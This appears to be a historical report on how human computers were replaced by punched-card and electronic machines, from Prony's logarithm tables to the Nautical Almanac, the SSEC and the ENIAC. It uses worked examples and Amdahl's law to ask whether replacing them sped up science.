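# How electronic computers replaced human computers, and whether science sped up

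## What human computers did, and how machines replaced them

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who carried out calculations by fixed rules, on paper or with a desk calculator. Observatories, almanac offices, armies and laboratories employed human computers, and the word dates back to at least 1613. The mathematician Alan Turing stressed in 1950 that a human computer had no authority to depart from the rules. By then the job was already disappearing. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had finished the ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, in 1945 and had shown it to the public in 1946. Over roughly the next twenty years, programmable digital machines took over nearly all the calculating that people had done for science.

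### How a computing office worked

The work began with a scientist's mathematical problem, such as where Mercury would be on each night of the next year. A planner with mathematical training chose the formulas, broke them down into additions, subtractions, multiplications and look-ups in printed tables, and laid out these steps on a worksheet. The historian David Alan Grier (2017) compares the usual layout to a spreadsheet: the left-hand column listed the steps, and each column to the right showed them worked from a different starting value.

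The computers filled in the columns. Grier found no office that passed sheets from desk to desk like an assembly line. As far as he could tell, the planners put the worksheets in a central place and the computers picked the ones they wanted. The computers rarely had to decide anything. Jobs that did call for judgement, such as solving large sets of simultaneous equations, usually went to skilled people who needed no worksheet. For other jobs, training could be very short. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, a 2017 lecture by the historian Lorraine Daston, describes Edwin Dunkin, who started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen. On his first morning, after a few words of instruction, he began filling in a large book of printed forms for the position of Mercury.

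Errors were the main worry. One safeguard was to have two people do the same calculation and compare their answers. The British *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of positions for navigators, did something like this from the eighteenth century, using a computer, an "anti-computer" and a comparer for each month's figures. But the English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in an 1822 letter that independent computers who use the same faulty printed table will make the same errors. By about 1870, according to Grier, the better offices had stopped simply duplicating calculations. Instead, one person did the calculation and a second, usually from the planning staff, checked the results by the method of differences.

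The table of squares below shows how that method works. Each difference is the number to its left minus the number directly above that number. The last three columns repeat the calculation, but the computer has mistakenly written 35 for the square of six.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference | Square, with a slip | First difference | Second difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
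| 1 | 1 | | | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 2 | 35 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 | 49 | 13 | 2 | 49 | 14 | 4 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 | 2 | 64 | 15 | 1 |
| 9 | 81 | 17 | 2 | 81 | 17 | 2 |

The second difference of the squares is always 2, so extending the table requires no multiplication. Adding 2 to the last first difference, 17, gives 19, and adding 19 to 81 gives 100, the square of ten. A checker can also use the constant second difference to find mistakes. The single wrong entry changes a run of 2s to 1, 4, 1, which shows that the error is in the first disturbed row and that the entry is one too small.

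When computers build a table this way, one bad addition spoils every entry after it. The remedy is to work out an occasional entry independently, straight from the formula. Babbage argued that if the chain of additions arrives at the same number, the whole page must be right. The differences for logarithms and sines never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch the fourth or fifth difference changes so little that a planner can treat it as constant, then start afresh for the next stretch.

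### Halley's comet, Prony and Babbage

Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, begins with the return of Halley's comet. The pull of Jupiter and Saturn disturbs the comet's orbit, and the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut could solve his equations for this only numerically. In the summer of 1758 he recruited the astronomer Joseph-Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, a clockmaker's wife, and the three calculated together for nearly five months. Lalande and Lepaute worked on the two planets and Clairaut on the comet. They predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun on 13 April 1759, and were off by thirty-one days. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert dismissed the work as more laborious than deep, but other groups soon copied their method of splitting a long calculation among several people.

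Gaspard de Prony, an engineer at the French land-survey office, took the idea much further. In the 1790s the revolutionary government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to go with the metric system, and Prony said he would manufacture logarithms the way a factory makes pins. He split the work among three groups. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators used them to work out starting values and differences. The third and largest group, most of whom knew only elementary arithmetic, just added and subtracted. For the main table of logarithms, the second group supplied new starting values every two hundred entries, and the third group calculated the entries in between.

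Accounts of the project usually put sixty to eighty people in that third tier, many of them hairdressers who lost their work when the Revolution ended the fashion for elaborate wigs. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the payrolls and manuscripts and doubts both the headcount and the number of hairdressers. He thinks the project probably never had more than 20 or 25 computers at one time, and that perhaps two or three had been hairdressers. He dates the work to between 1793 and mid-1796. The French government never printed the tables as planned.

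Their influence came through Babbage. Prony had noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors often came from the people with the least education, and Babbage concluded that a machine could do work that needed so little thought. In his 1822 letter he proposed that his Difference Engine do the third tier's additions, and estimated that it would cut Prony's staff from ninety-six to twelve. He never completed a full engine. In 1832, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, he explained that an employer who divides up a process can buy exactly the skill each step requires, and need not pay an accomplished mathematician to do sums. Daston thinks that Prony's middle tier deserves more attention than the bottom one, because its members turned mathematics into instructions that somebody or something else could follow, a job that grew as machines arrived.

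### Who did the work

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, most computers were men and boys. Some worked at home and were paid by the piece, while others, like Dunkin, worked in an office. Women joined in large numbers later. Grier notes that most computing offices hired them only after businesses had begun employing women as clerks and bookkeepers, and the Harvard Observatory began hiring women in 1876. The First World War then took many men away from computing just as armies needed artillery and navigation tables, and many of the women who replaced them had been to college.

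Money was a large part of the reason. Harvard's women accepted half the going rate for men, according to a review of Grier's later book in The New Atlantis, and Daston calls low pay the main attraction of female labour generally. Educated women also had few other jobs open to them. Grier describes some human computers as near equals of the scientists they worked for, shut out of a scientific career by class, schooling, sex or ethnicity. Elizabeth Webb Wilson, who had won her university's mathematics prize, computed range tables for the US Army in 1918. After the war she could not find another computing job and became a schoolteacher.

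The people in a computing office cost little to employ and were often much more capable than the work required. Their low wages gave managers less reason to buy machines, and their ability meant they could move on to other tasks once the machines came.

### The stages of replacement

Machines arrived in several waves, and the early ones did not replace human computers. The first reliable desk calculator, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its makers sold only about 500 between 1821 and 1865. By 1910 some 18,000 were in use, mainly in insurance and other offices. Scientists were slower to adopt them. A French survey of calculating machines, which Daston cites, reported as late as 1933 that scientists still relied mostly on mental arithmetic, paper and printed tables.

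Punched-card machines, which read numbers coded as holes in cards and then sorted and added them, were first used on a large scale in the US census of 1890. They were not used for the *Nautical Almanac* until the end of the 1920s. Relay machines, which calculated with electromagnetic switches, came next. Bell Telephone Laboratories had one running by 1940, and Harvard's much larger Mark I, built by IBM, followed in 1944. The ENIAC used electronic valves instead of moving switches.

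Hand computing was still a large undertaking in 1940, when the Mathematical Tables Project, an American work-relief scheme, employed more than 300 human computers, half of them using pencil and paper, according to The Christian Science Monitor. It came to an end once institutions could buy electronic computers. The first UNIVAC went to the US Census Bureau in 1951, and IBM began selling its Model 701 in 1952. By then, Grier writes, most of the wartime computing groups had disbanded and electronic computers were steadily replacing the rest. Some of the staff stayed on to operate the new machines or to check programs by recalculating the results by hand. As late as 1954, the physicist Philip Morse organised a large conference for human computers because he believed they still had plenty to do. But the large computing offices were gone within two decades of the war, according to a review for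 the Mathematical Association of America.

### Why hand computing lasted so long on small jobs

A person can finish a small job sooner than a machine that adds a thousand times faster, because somebody first has to prepare the machine. In a hypothetical case, a row of a worksheet takes a person ten minutes and a machine ten seconds, but the machine needs three eight-hour days of preparation. One person would finish first on any job shorter than about 146 rows, and ten people sharing the rows would finish first on jobs of up to about 1,700. Most scientific calculations before 1945 were one-off jobs of modest size, and a team with a good worksheet could start on them the same morning.

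Preparing calculations for machines took a lot of work, even after the machines were established. When Leslie Comrie, superintendent of the *Nautical Almanac*, brought in calculating and punched-card machines around 1930, he found that preparing the work for the machines and their operators made up 20 or 30% of the whole calculation. One table of the Moon's positions had previously required a single instruction to one experienced man. It now took six or seven people and 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions. The new methods were still at least 20% cheaper, partly because the operators were young women on low wages, but this was a modest saving given how much faster the machines did the arithmetic. The work of preparation helped protect human computers from replacement until electronic machines could store programs, which meant that a routine written once could be reused in later calculations,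 including other people's.

### Substitution, augmentation and the time saved

Comrie's machines augmented human computers, while the later electronic ones substituted for them. *Augmentation* means that a tool makes a person better or faster at a task the person still does. A human computer with a desk calculator still worked through the sheet. *Substitution* means that a machine does a research task that a person was employed to do, as the electronic computer did when it worked through the sheet itself. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, treats the choice between augmenting people and replacing them as a matter of the designers' goals. This report classifies machines by what happens to the task, regardless of the designer's intent or whether the displaced person finds other work. A machine can do both, as the electronic computer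 did when it replaced the human computer and augmented the scientist who had set the problem.

How much time substitution saves depends on the *calculation share*, written *s*: the fraction of a project's or field's research effort that goes into calculating. Let the whole project take one unit of time. Calculation takes *s* of it, and everything else (choosing the problem, building instruments, observing, interpreting, writing up) takes 1 − *s*. If calculation becomes *k* times faster, its part shrinks to *s*/*k* and the rest stays as it was, so

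overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With *s* = 20% and *k* = 1,000, the bottom of the fraction is 0.8002 and the project runs 1.25 times as fast. A machine a million times faster would hardly improve on that, because the 80% of the work that is not calculation has become the bottleneck, the task that limits the speed of the whole project. With *s* = 90%, the same thousandfold machine makes the project almost ten times as fast.

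Prony's project, which inspired Babbage, had an unusually high share. If about 80 of its 96 people did nothing but add and subtract, *s* was about 83% by headcount, and even an infinitely fast machine could have made the work at most six times as fast. (Babbage got an eightfold cut in staff partly because the formulas already existed, so a second project would need fewer mathematicians.) With Roegel's lower count of 20 to 25 computers and the same 16 other people, the limit falls to between 2.2 and 2.6 times.

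The formula treats the rest of the work as fixed, but Comrie's experience shows that a machine can add to it. A more serious limitation is that the formula holds only if scientists keep solving the same problems. A scientist with a fast machine may take up a problem that nobody would have tried by hand, so there is no earlier solution time to compare with.

Past research tools brought no visible jump in the pace of science. One reply is that those tools only helped researchers, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) will replace the researchers. Electronic machines did replace human computers, so we can test that reply against this case.

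## Astronomical and mathematical tables

The oldest computing offices produced printed tables for astronomy. The most important was the *ephemeris*, which lists the positions of the Sun, Moon, planets and stars at regular intervals. Sailors used it to find their longitude. A navigator measured the angle between the Moon and a known star, looked up the Greenwich time at which that angle was predicted, and compared it with local time. Each hour of difference meant fifteen degrees of longitude.

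Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, published the first British *Nautical Almanac*, for the year 1767. His computers worked at home and followed tables of instructions with blanks for the answers. *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?*, in Times Higher Education, likens these tables to programs. In 1831 a new superintendent gathered the work into one office, and the United States founded its own Nautical Almanac Office in 1849. Because these offices produced the same kind of result for so long, their pace is easy to measure by the time needed to calculate one position.

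### The Moon by hand

To predict where a planet would be, an astronomer used the law of gravity to derive a long sum of sines and cosines, each representing one regular disturbance of the orbit. The astronomer then turned the sum into tables, so that a human computer only had to look up the parts and combine them. Calculating one position of Venus from the American tables of 1895 took only 27 look-ups and about twenty minutes of arithmetic, according to Sky & Telescope's *How did early astronomers calculate accurate solar system positions?*

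The Moon's position was far harder to predict because the Sun constantly disturbs the Moon's path around the Earth. The astronomer Ernest Brown spent fourteen years on a theory of the Moon's motion, which he published in 1908. The theory had more than 1,400 terms, and the tables based on it, published in 1919, filled 660 pages. In *A task that exceeded the technology*, the historian Olley cites an estimate by Comrie of the British almanac office that two people using Brown's tables needed a day to calculate the Moon's noon and midnight positions for a single day.

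*A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (Sadler, 2008) describes the office as Sadler found it in 1930, six years before he took charge. Besides the superintendent, it had three permanent assistants and a number of temporary staff, most of them women. An experienced human computer needed about six hours to calculate the Moon's position for a single date from Brown's tables, and less time per date when working through a regular series. Sadler's first job was to fill in the Moon's hourly positions between noon and midnight using the method of differences.

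The junior staff filled in worksheets with a column for each date, and a packet of 61 sheets covered a year. A woman usually did one line of the calculation across the whole packet, put it on the supervisor's desk and asked what to do next. Sadler thought the system bored anyone with reasonable ability, and looking back he believed that most of the staff could have learned to do several steps in their heads. The office paid a penny per hundred figures for some routine work.

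Even experts made mistakes with Brown's tables. Comrie asked Andrew Crommelin, a retired astronomer who had helped to calculate the 1910 return of Halley's comet, to check the office's figures by independently working out the Moon's position at hundred-day intervals. Very few of his answers matched, and those that did matched by accident. Sadler spent many sessions at Crommelin's house tracking down the differences, and found that Crommelin had misread instructions, misused the tables and made arithmetic errors. The office's figures were right, apart from a few minor queries.

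### Comrie's punched cards

Comrie saw that punched-card machines could do the adding. Each of the Moon's regular disturbances runs through a cycle, and he had the values for each cycle punched onto a pack of cards, one card for each half-day. For a given date, an operator took the next card from every pack and grouped them. A tabulator added the numbers on the cards and printed the total, and a sorter returned the cards to their packs for later dates. Because the cycles all had different lengths, operators might use a card twenty times, but never with the same set of other cards.

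According to Comrie's own account, quoted in Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie*, his staff punched 20 million holes in half a million cards and had to start six months before the sorter and tabulator arrived. The machines then added about 100 million figures in seven months, covering the main terms in the Moon's motion from 1935 to 2000. The work cost less than £1,500, and he estimated that it would have cost at least £6,000 by hand.

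This was a much bigger saving than the 20% or so that Comrie claimed for his new methods elsewhere. The job suited the machines unusually well because it was nearly all addition and reused the same cards many times. Comrie thought it wasteful to punch a number on a card and use it only once. The gain looks larger still when measured in time. The run covered about 47,500 half-days. At the 20 to 30 figures a second that Comrie reported, the adding comes to about a minute and a half for each half-day, where a person needed hours. But people still had to calculate the smaller terms and combine everything, and in 1935 the office had not yet finished the last stages.

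The machines also needed human operators. The office had to borrow time on tabulators at other establishments, and sent two of its staff there with boxes of cards. One fed the tabulator and the sorter while the other mixed the cards by hand at the speed of the machine. Worn cards jammed and tore, and the operators then had to piece together the scraps, punch new cards and start again. A later job, calculating the positions of the planets from 1940 to 1960, used a punch that could multiply. This machine created more work for people outside the office, because the job needed between a quarter and half a million values of sines and cosines. They worked out most of these in their heads from printed tables, for piece rates.

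### Eckert, IBM and the SSEC

Brown visited Comrie in the summer of 1928 and was delighted to see machines adding his figures. His student Wallace Eckert, an astronomer at Columbia University in New York, took up the idea in the 1930s with machines that IBM lent him free of charge. Eckert went further than Comrie by having IBM build a switch that moved the machines automatically from one stage of a calculation to the next, and by using them for *numerical integration*. This method starts from a body's known position and speed, calculates the forces on it, moves it forward by a short step, and repeats. Astronomers had mostly avoided it because it takes so much arithmetic. Each step depends on the one before, so an office cannot divide the work by giving January to one human computer and February to another.

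Brown and Eckert also tested Brown's theory of the Moon. They put its hundreds of terms back into Newton's equations of motion to see what was left over, since a perfect solution would leave nothing. George Airy, a nineteenth-century Astronomer Royal, had tried the same kind of calculation but gave up when he found an error in his work. Punched cards let Eckert keep track of the thousands of terms in the calculation, and before Brown died in 1938, Eckert told him that the theory basically held.

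From 1940 to 1945 Eckert ran the almanac office at the US Naval Observatory, where the urgent job was producing an almanac for airmen. The almanac had 730 pages a year, with some 3,000 figures on each. For the first regular issue, in 1941, printers set the type by hand from machine-made figures. Columbia University Computing History's *World War II American Air and Nautical Almanacs* reports that the first proofs contained 840 errors and the corrected proofs still had 68. From 1942 Eckert printed the pages directly from punched cards on a modified IBM machine. This removed the typesetting, and nobody ever reported a wrong figure in the almanacs. By then much of the delay and most of the risk of error had come from copying the numbers, so a machine could help most there.

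After the war IBM put Eckert in charge of a new research laboratory at Columbia, and he drew up most of the specifications for the Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator (SSEC). IBM put the machine on show at its New York headquarters in January 1948. It was a hybrid, with 12,500 electronic valves and about 21,000 slower relays. Its first task was to calculate the Moon's position directly from Brown's theory, without the short cuts Brown had built into his tables. Each position required 11,000 additions and subtractions, 9,000 multiplications and 2,000 look-ups in a stored table, according to da Cruz (2003), and the machine did this in seven minutes, or eight according to Olley.

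IBM's *The Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator* describes a plan to compute the moon's position at six-hour intervals for the past hundred years and the next hundred, and claims that the job would have taken a million mathematicians a lifetime. This claim is greatly exaggerated. At one operation a minute, a person with a desk calculator would need about 370 hours for each position, so a million people would finish in under three weeks.

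On those assumptions, the SSEC did the arithmetic about 3,000 times as fast as a person. But no almanac office did all that arithmetic by hand, because Brown had already done most of it in preparing his tables. The SSEC was only about fifty times as fast as a human computer who used the tables and took six hours. Comrie's tabulators had handled each date faster than the SSEC did, since they only added numbers that Brown had already worked out. The SSEC's main contribution was accuracy. Olley sees this as a sign of how much the labor of calculation had limited astronomers' predictions.

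Astronomers used this accuracy to keep time. By the 1930s, comparisons of the Moon's observed positions with Brown's theory had helped show that the Earth's rotation rate varies, which makes it an imperfect clock. The International Astronomical Union therefore set up a new standard, ephemeris time, based on the Moon's motion. To find the time, an astronomer observes the Moon's position and looks up when the table predicts it, so any error in the table becomes an error in the time. Eckert's new table, which covered twenty years, became the standard for the American and British almanac offices.

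IBM also credits the SSEC with laying the foundations for the Moon landings. The claim has some basis, because *JPL Lunar Ephemeris Number 4*, a table that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) prepared for spacecraft, was a corrected form of the improved Brown theory. But according to Olley, JPL found in the late 1960s that even the refined theory was not accurate enough for its purposes, so it developed numerical integration for the Moon instead.

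The SSEC had already done this for the planets. Eckert, Brouwer and Clemence (1951), in *Coordinates of 5 outer planets, 1653-2060*, calculated the positions of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune and Pluto over four centuries. They calculated all five together because each planet pulls on the others, and gave positions at forty-day intervals, according to MacTutor's *Eckert Wallace*, or about 3,700 dates and more than 18,000 positions in all. *Present and future requirements for planetary ephemerides* explains that the new figures replaced defective theories of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The published positions of the outer planets were based on them until 1984. The machine made practical a method that had been too laborious for almanac work.

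### How much faster did the astronomy go?

In about 1957 Eckert returned to Airy's method to improve Brown's theory of the Moon, working first with his assistant Rebecca Jones and then with Harry Smith, a graduate student in mathematics. For their first improved solution they had to solve more than 3,000 equations with 3,000 unknowns. These were far too many for a computer's memory at the time, so Smith and Eckert divided the problem into blocks of a few hundred and chose a suitable method for each block. Smith wrote more than twenty programs, with over 50,000 words of instructions. By 1965 they had done most of the work and made the theory nearly a hundred times as accurate. *The moon and its orbit* (Physics Today, 1965) reported that the new calculation had corrected a fluctuating error of three-tenths of a second in the astronomical time standard.

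Smith put the total running time of the various solutions at several hundred hours, the equivalent of a few months of full-time work, but the project took about eight years. So a faster machine alone could not have shortened it much, although one with a larger memory would have saved some of the planning. Choosing the method and writing the programs had become the bottleneck. Olley still thinks computers made a real difference to the pace of this work. A successful theory of the Moon had once taken a lifetime, but an astronomer with a computer could hope to try several approaches and finish them.

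Other parts of the almanac hardly changed. Until 1984, almanacs used theories of the Sun, Mercury, Venus and Mars that Simon Newcomb had published in the 1890s. From 1960 to 1980, electronic computers worked through Newcomb's tables as people had before them. They completely replaced human computers for these bodies, but Newcomb's theories still limited the accuracy of the predictions.

### The Mathematical Tables Project

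Scientists and engineers also needed tables of mathematical functions, such as logarithms, exponentials and sines. The largest organisation ever set up to calculate them by hand began in New York in 1938, as a relief scheme for the unemployed. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), a federal job-creation agency, paid the human computers. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, funded the premises, the equipment and a few mathematicians to run the project. At its height the project employed about 450 people.

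NIST's *Prehistory*, a history by the Bureau's successor, explains how the project worked. Its head was Arnold Lowan, a physicist who had left Romania to escape anti-Jewish violence. Its chief mathematician was Gertrude Blanch, whose excellent work Lowan had noticed in his evening class on relativity. She already had a doctorate in mathematics but had not been able to find a job as a mathematician. Blanch's planning committee broke each function down into steps and wrote the worksheets. The project existed to give people work, so it had little reason to save labour. It had only a few second-hand adding machines, which the mathematicians kept for starting values and for checking.

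Most of the computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so the planners had them write positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black made black and red plus red made red. If a sum mixed the colours, they had to pass the sheet to Group 2, who could do the subtraction it required. Prony had divided his work by skill in much the same way.

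The project produced 37 volumes of tables of consistently high quality. Other scientists were slow to respect the tables because of the stigma of relief work, though it helped when Cornelius Lanczos, a physicist who had worked with Einstein, joined the planners. After the WPA ended its support in early 1943, Lowan kept a smaller group going with war work, including tables for the LORAN radio navigation system, bombing plans for clearing minefields, and calculations for the atomic bomb project, though the computers did not know what those calculations were for.

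The Navy paid for the project for a time after the war. In 1948 the Bureau moved about 25 of the staff to Washington, where they became its Computation Laboratory, and the New York office closed. Blanch had turned mathematics into steps for the relief workers to carry out. She continued this work after they had gone, running the computing at another of the Bureau's new institutes, in Los Angeles.

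### From more tables to almost none

At first, electronic computers seemed ideal for making tables. More new tables appeared in the 1950s than in any earlier decade, according to a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Some of the older table makers hoped that this would continue, but people with access to a computer could usually calculate the values they needed without a table.

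The reason is that a program can work out a value at the moment it needs one. For a small angle *x*, measured in radians, the sine is very nearly

*x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120.

For *x* = 0.5 this gives 0.479427, and the correct value is 0.479426. A person would rather look up the sine than do several multiplications, especially if the calculation needs hundreds of sines. An electronic computer could do the multiplications in a fraction of a second, while a large table used up memory, which was scarce in early computers. The SSEC still used a small table of sines, which it kept in its relays. Once programmers had a routine for calculating sines, they could use it in every later program without consulting a book of tables.

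In 1959 the field's main journal, *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, changed its name to *Mathematics of Computation*. Over the next two decades new tables became rare. School and undergraduate tables stayed in use until pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s.

The National Bureau of Standards published the best-known book in this tradition, the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, in 1964, when tables were already falling out of use. The book grew out of a 1954 conference on tables, and its editors, Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, had both worked on the Mathematical Tables Project. Much of its thousand or so pages consisted of tables, but it also gathered the formulas and approximations that programmers needed to write their own routines. These remained useful, and the replacement that the Bureau's successor published in 2010 kept the formulas but left out nearly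 all the tables.

Electronic computers first did the table makers' work faster and then removed most of the need for it. A count of tables per year would show a boom followed by a collapse, but neither would be good evidence of the pace of science. Scientists benefited because they no longer spent time looking up numbers, interpolating between them and copying them out.

### The Harvard plates

Women at the Harvard Observatory were also called computers, but they spent much of their time on different work, examining photographs of the sky on glass plates. They measured the stars' brightness, looked for any stars that had changed, and classified stars by their spectra, the bands of colour into which a prism spreads their light.

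Henrietta Leavitt, a Radcliffe graduate, came to the observatory in the 1890s. She compared plates taken on different nights to find variable stars, whose brightness rises and falls. By 1908 she had listed 1,777 of them in the Magellanic Clouds, now known to be two small neighbouring galaxies. Her best-known result, published in 1912, was that among 25 variables in the smaller cloud, the brighter stars took longer to complete a cycle. The stars in the cloud are all at about the same distance from us, so those that look brighter do give off more light.

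This gave astronomers a way to measure distance. If two such stars have the same period, they give off the same amount of light. If one looks a hundred times fainter, it must be ten times as far away, because apparent brightness falls with the square of distance. In the 1920s Edwin Hubble used such stars to show that the Andromeda nebula lies far outside the Milky Way. Leavitt had little chance to follow up her discovery. Her employers praised her but did not promote her or let her choose her own research, as The Christian Science Monitor recounts.

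An early electronic computer could not have done Leavitt's job, because it took in numbers from cards or tape and could not read a photographic plate. Somebody would first have had to find each star, judge its brightness against its neighbours and write down a figure, which was most of the work. The remaining arithmetic, such as fitting a line through 25 points, was a small job by hand, so even an infinitely fast calculator would barely have shortened her research. Machines that could scan plates automatically did not come into use until around 1970.

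There is little sign that science lost any discoveries when electronic computers took over routine calculation. The first jobs they replaced were like that of a junior computer at the almanac office, who carried out one line of a worksheet across a year of dates and had almost no chance of noticing anything about the Moon. A relief worker in New York who added black numbers to black numbers had almost no chance of a discovery either. Leavitt's case suggests that losing some routine posts could harm science, because someone who handles all the data may notice what the person who ordered the measurements has missed. But she worked with whole stars, and could compare their brightness and periods directly.

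The change to electronic computers may have deprived some people of training. Sadler, who went on to run the office, wrote that hunting for Crommelin's errors taught him more about Brown's tables than almost anything else could have. But he had arrived with a mathematics degree from Cambridge. Two brothers he worked beside had calculated there for many years, very fast and almost without error, yet knew little of the theory behind their rules. Programming later offered a similar way into the field. Smith knew no astronomy when he joined Eckert, and neither did Sarah Bellesheim, who wrote the programs for Eckert's last theory of the Moon. Both learned what they needed on the job, and Bellesheim continued working on the theory for five years after Eckert's death.

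## Artillery firing tables and the ENIAC

In the Second World War the US Army needed firing tables for each new gun as soon as the gun was ready, whereas almanac offices could start on a table years before anyone needed it. A *firing table* is a small booklet in which a gun crew looks up how high to raise the barrel for a target at a given distance, with corrections for wind, temperature and other conditions. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961).

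The Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland prepared the tables. Its staff had measurements from test firings, but they could not test every elevation in every kind of weather. Human computers calculated the rest. They worked out the shell's path, or trajectory, for many elevations, and then again for a head wind, thinner air or a slower shell. A table usually needed 2,000 trajectories or more. Each calculation started with an elevation and produced a distance, but a gunner knows the distance and needs the elevation, so the computers then worked backwards between neighbouring trajectories, a method called inverse interpolation.

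### One trajectory, step by step

Without air, a shell would follow a simple curve. Air resistance complicates the calculation because it depends on the shell's speed, which keeps changing. Computers therefore used numerical integration, the method Wallace Eckert applied to the planets, to calculate the shell's path one short step at a time.

Suppose that a shell leaves the gun at 500 metres a second, moving forward at 400 and upward at 300. Gravity takes 10 off the upward speed every second. Suppose also that air resistance slows the shell each second by the square of its speed divided by 5,000, which at the start is 500²/5,000 = 50. Resistance acts along the line of flight, so it takes 40 off the forward speed and 30 off the upward speed. The first estimate for the end of the first second is

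forward speed = 400 − 40 = 360,

upward speed = 300 − 30 − 10 = 260.

Both figures are slightly too low, because resistance weakens as the shell slows down. At the estimated speeds, resistance would take off only about 32 and 23 metres a second. The computer averages the resistance at the start and end of the step, which gives 36 and 26.5, and repeats the step to get speeds of 364 and 263.5. A third try changes these speeds by less than half a metre a second, so the computer moves on to the next second. The computer calculates the distances from the average speed during each step.

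| Seconds | Forward speed | Upward speed | Metres from the gun | Height in metres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 364 | 263 | 382 | 282 |
| 2 | 334 | 232 | 731 | 529 |

The rows continue until the height returns to zero. Real trajectories were harder to calculate, because air resistance does not follow such a simple rule near the speed of sound and the air gets thinner as the shell climbs. The American astronomer Forest Ray Moulton had brought this method of repeated approximation into Army ballistics. The historian Bullynck describes how artillery officers in the early 1920s turned Moulton's mathematics into manuals and blank forms for human computers. One trajectory took about 750 multiplications. As with the planets, people could not split the steps of one calculation among themselves, but a hundred people could work on a hundred different trajectories.

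### The wartime backlog

When the war began, the laboratory had only a handful of human computers. The staff eventually grew to about 200, according to *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945). J. Presper Eckert, the ENIAC's chief engineer, was not related to Wallace Eckert. Many of the 200 worked in Philadelphia, where the Army opened a second computing office in 1942 at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering.

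Fritz (1996), in *The Women of ENIAC*, collected the memories of women who worked in Philadelphia. They recalled a staff of about 70, 80 or 100, probably because they were describing different dates. Nearly all the staff were women. The Army first recruited mathematics graduates, then graduates in other subjects, and finally people straight from high school, whom it trained in classes. The staff worked six days a week in two shifts, and the evening shift continued trajectory calculations that the day shift had left unfinished. Kathleen McNulty, who joined in 1942 with a mathematics degree, had never heard of numerical integration. She learned little from the textbook her employers gave her, and understood the job only when somebody showed her each step on the worksheet.

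The Moore School also had a differential analyser, a machine whose turning shafts and wheels represented changing quantities such as speed and distance. Aberdeen had a smaller one. The amplifiers in these machines often failed near the end of a long run, and the operators then lost the whole calculation. Engineers at the Moore School replaced the amplifiers with electronic ones and made other improvements, which together increased the analysers' output at least tenfold, according to *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961).

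Accounts disagree on how long one trajectory took. Weik, who worked at the laboratory, gives 20 hours with a desk calculator and 15 minutes on the analyser for a shell that flies for 60 seconds. The American Physical Society (APS) doubles both figures, to as much as 40 hours and about 30 minutes, while the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours by desk calculator. Long flights take more steps than short ones, which may explain some of the difference. For the ENIAC, both Weik and the university give 30 seconds. On Weik's figures, the trajectories for a table would take:

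| Method | One trajectory | 2,000 trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with a desk calculator | 20 hours | 40,000 hours |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 500 hours |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 17 hours |

On a wartime schedule, 40,000 hours of work would take one person about 17 years, or a hundred people about two months. The figure for the analyser fits the historian Paul Edwards's estimate that Aberdeen's machine produced about one table every thirty days. To finish a table, people with desk calculators still had to turn the analyser's trajectories into the figures that gunners used.

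The backlog kept growing despite the Moore School's help (Polachek, 1997, *Before the ENIAC*). The War Department (1946) later said that a lack of tables could have left guns piled up at the depots, but that the effort put into the calculations prevented this.

### The ENIAC and its first programmers

John Mauchly, a physicist at the Moore School, proposed an electronic calculating machine in August 1942. The Army signed a contract for it in June 1943 and eventually paid almost $487,000. Eckert, Mauchly and their team finished the machine in the autumn of 1945, after the war had ended, so it calculated no firing tables for wartime use.

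The ENIAC had about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Its twenty accumulators could each store a ten-digit number and add another to it, and the machine could do 5,000 additions a second. A multiplication took about three thousandths of a second. At first, people set up each problem by setting switches and running cables between the units, instead of giving the machine a list of instructions. When one unit finished, it sent a pulse that started the next. Fritz, who worked on the machine, compared this to building a new special-purpose computer out of the ENIAC's parts for every problem.

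In 1945 the laboratory looked among its human computers for people to do this. Lila Todd, who supervised one of the eight sections in Philadelphia, recalled that supervisors could not be candidates, because work on the firing tables could not be delayed, and that each had to suggest someone they could spare. The laboratory eventually chose six women: Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Betty Snyder, Ruth Lichterman and Marlyn Wescoff. Most had degrees in mathematics, but Snyder had studied journalism, and Wescoff had taken no mathematics at college.

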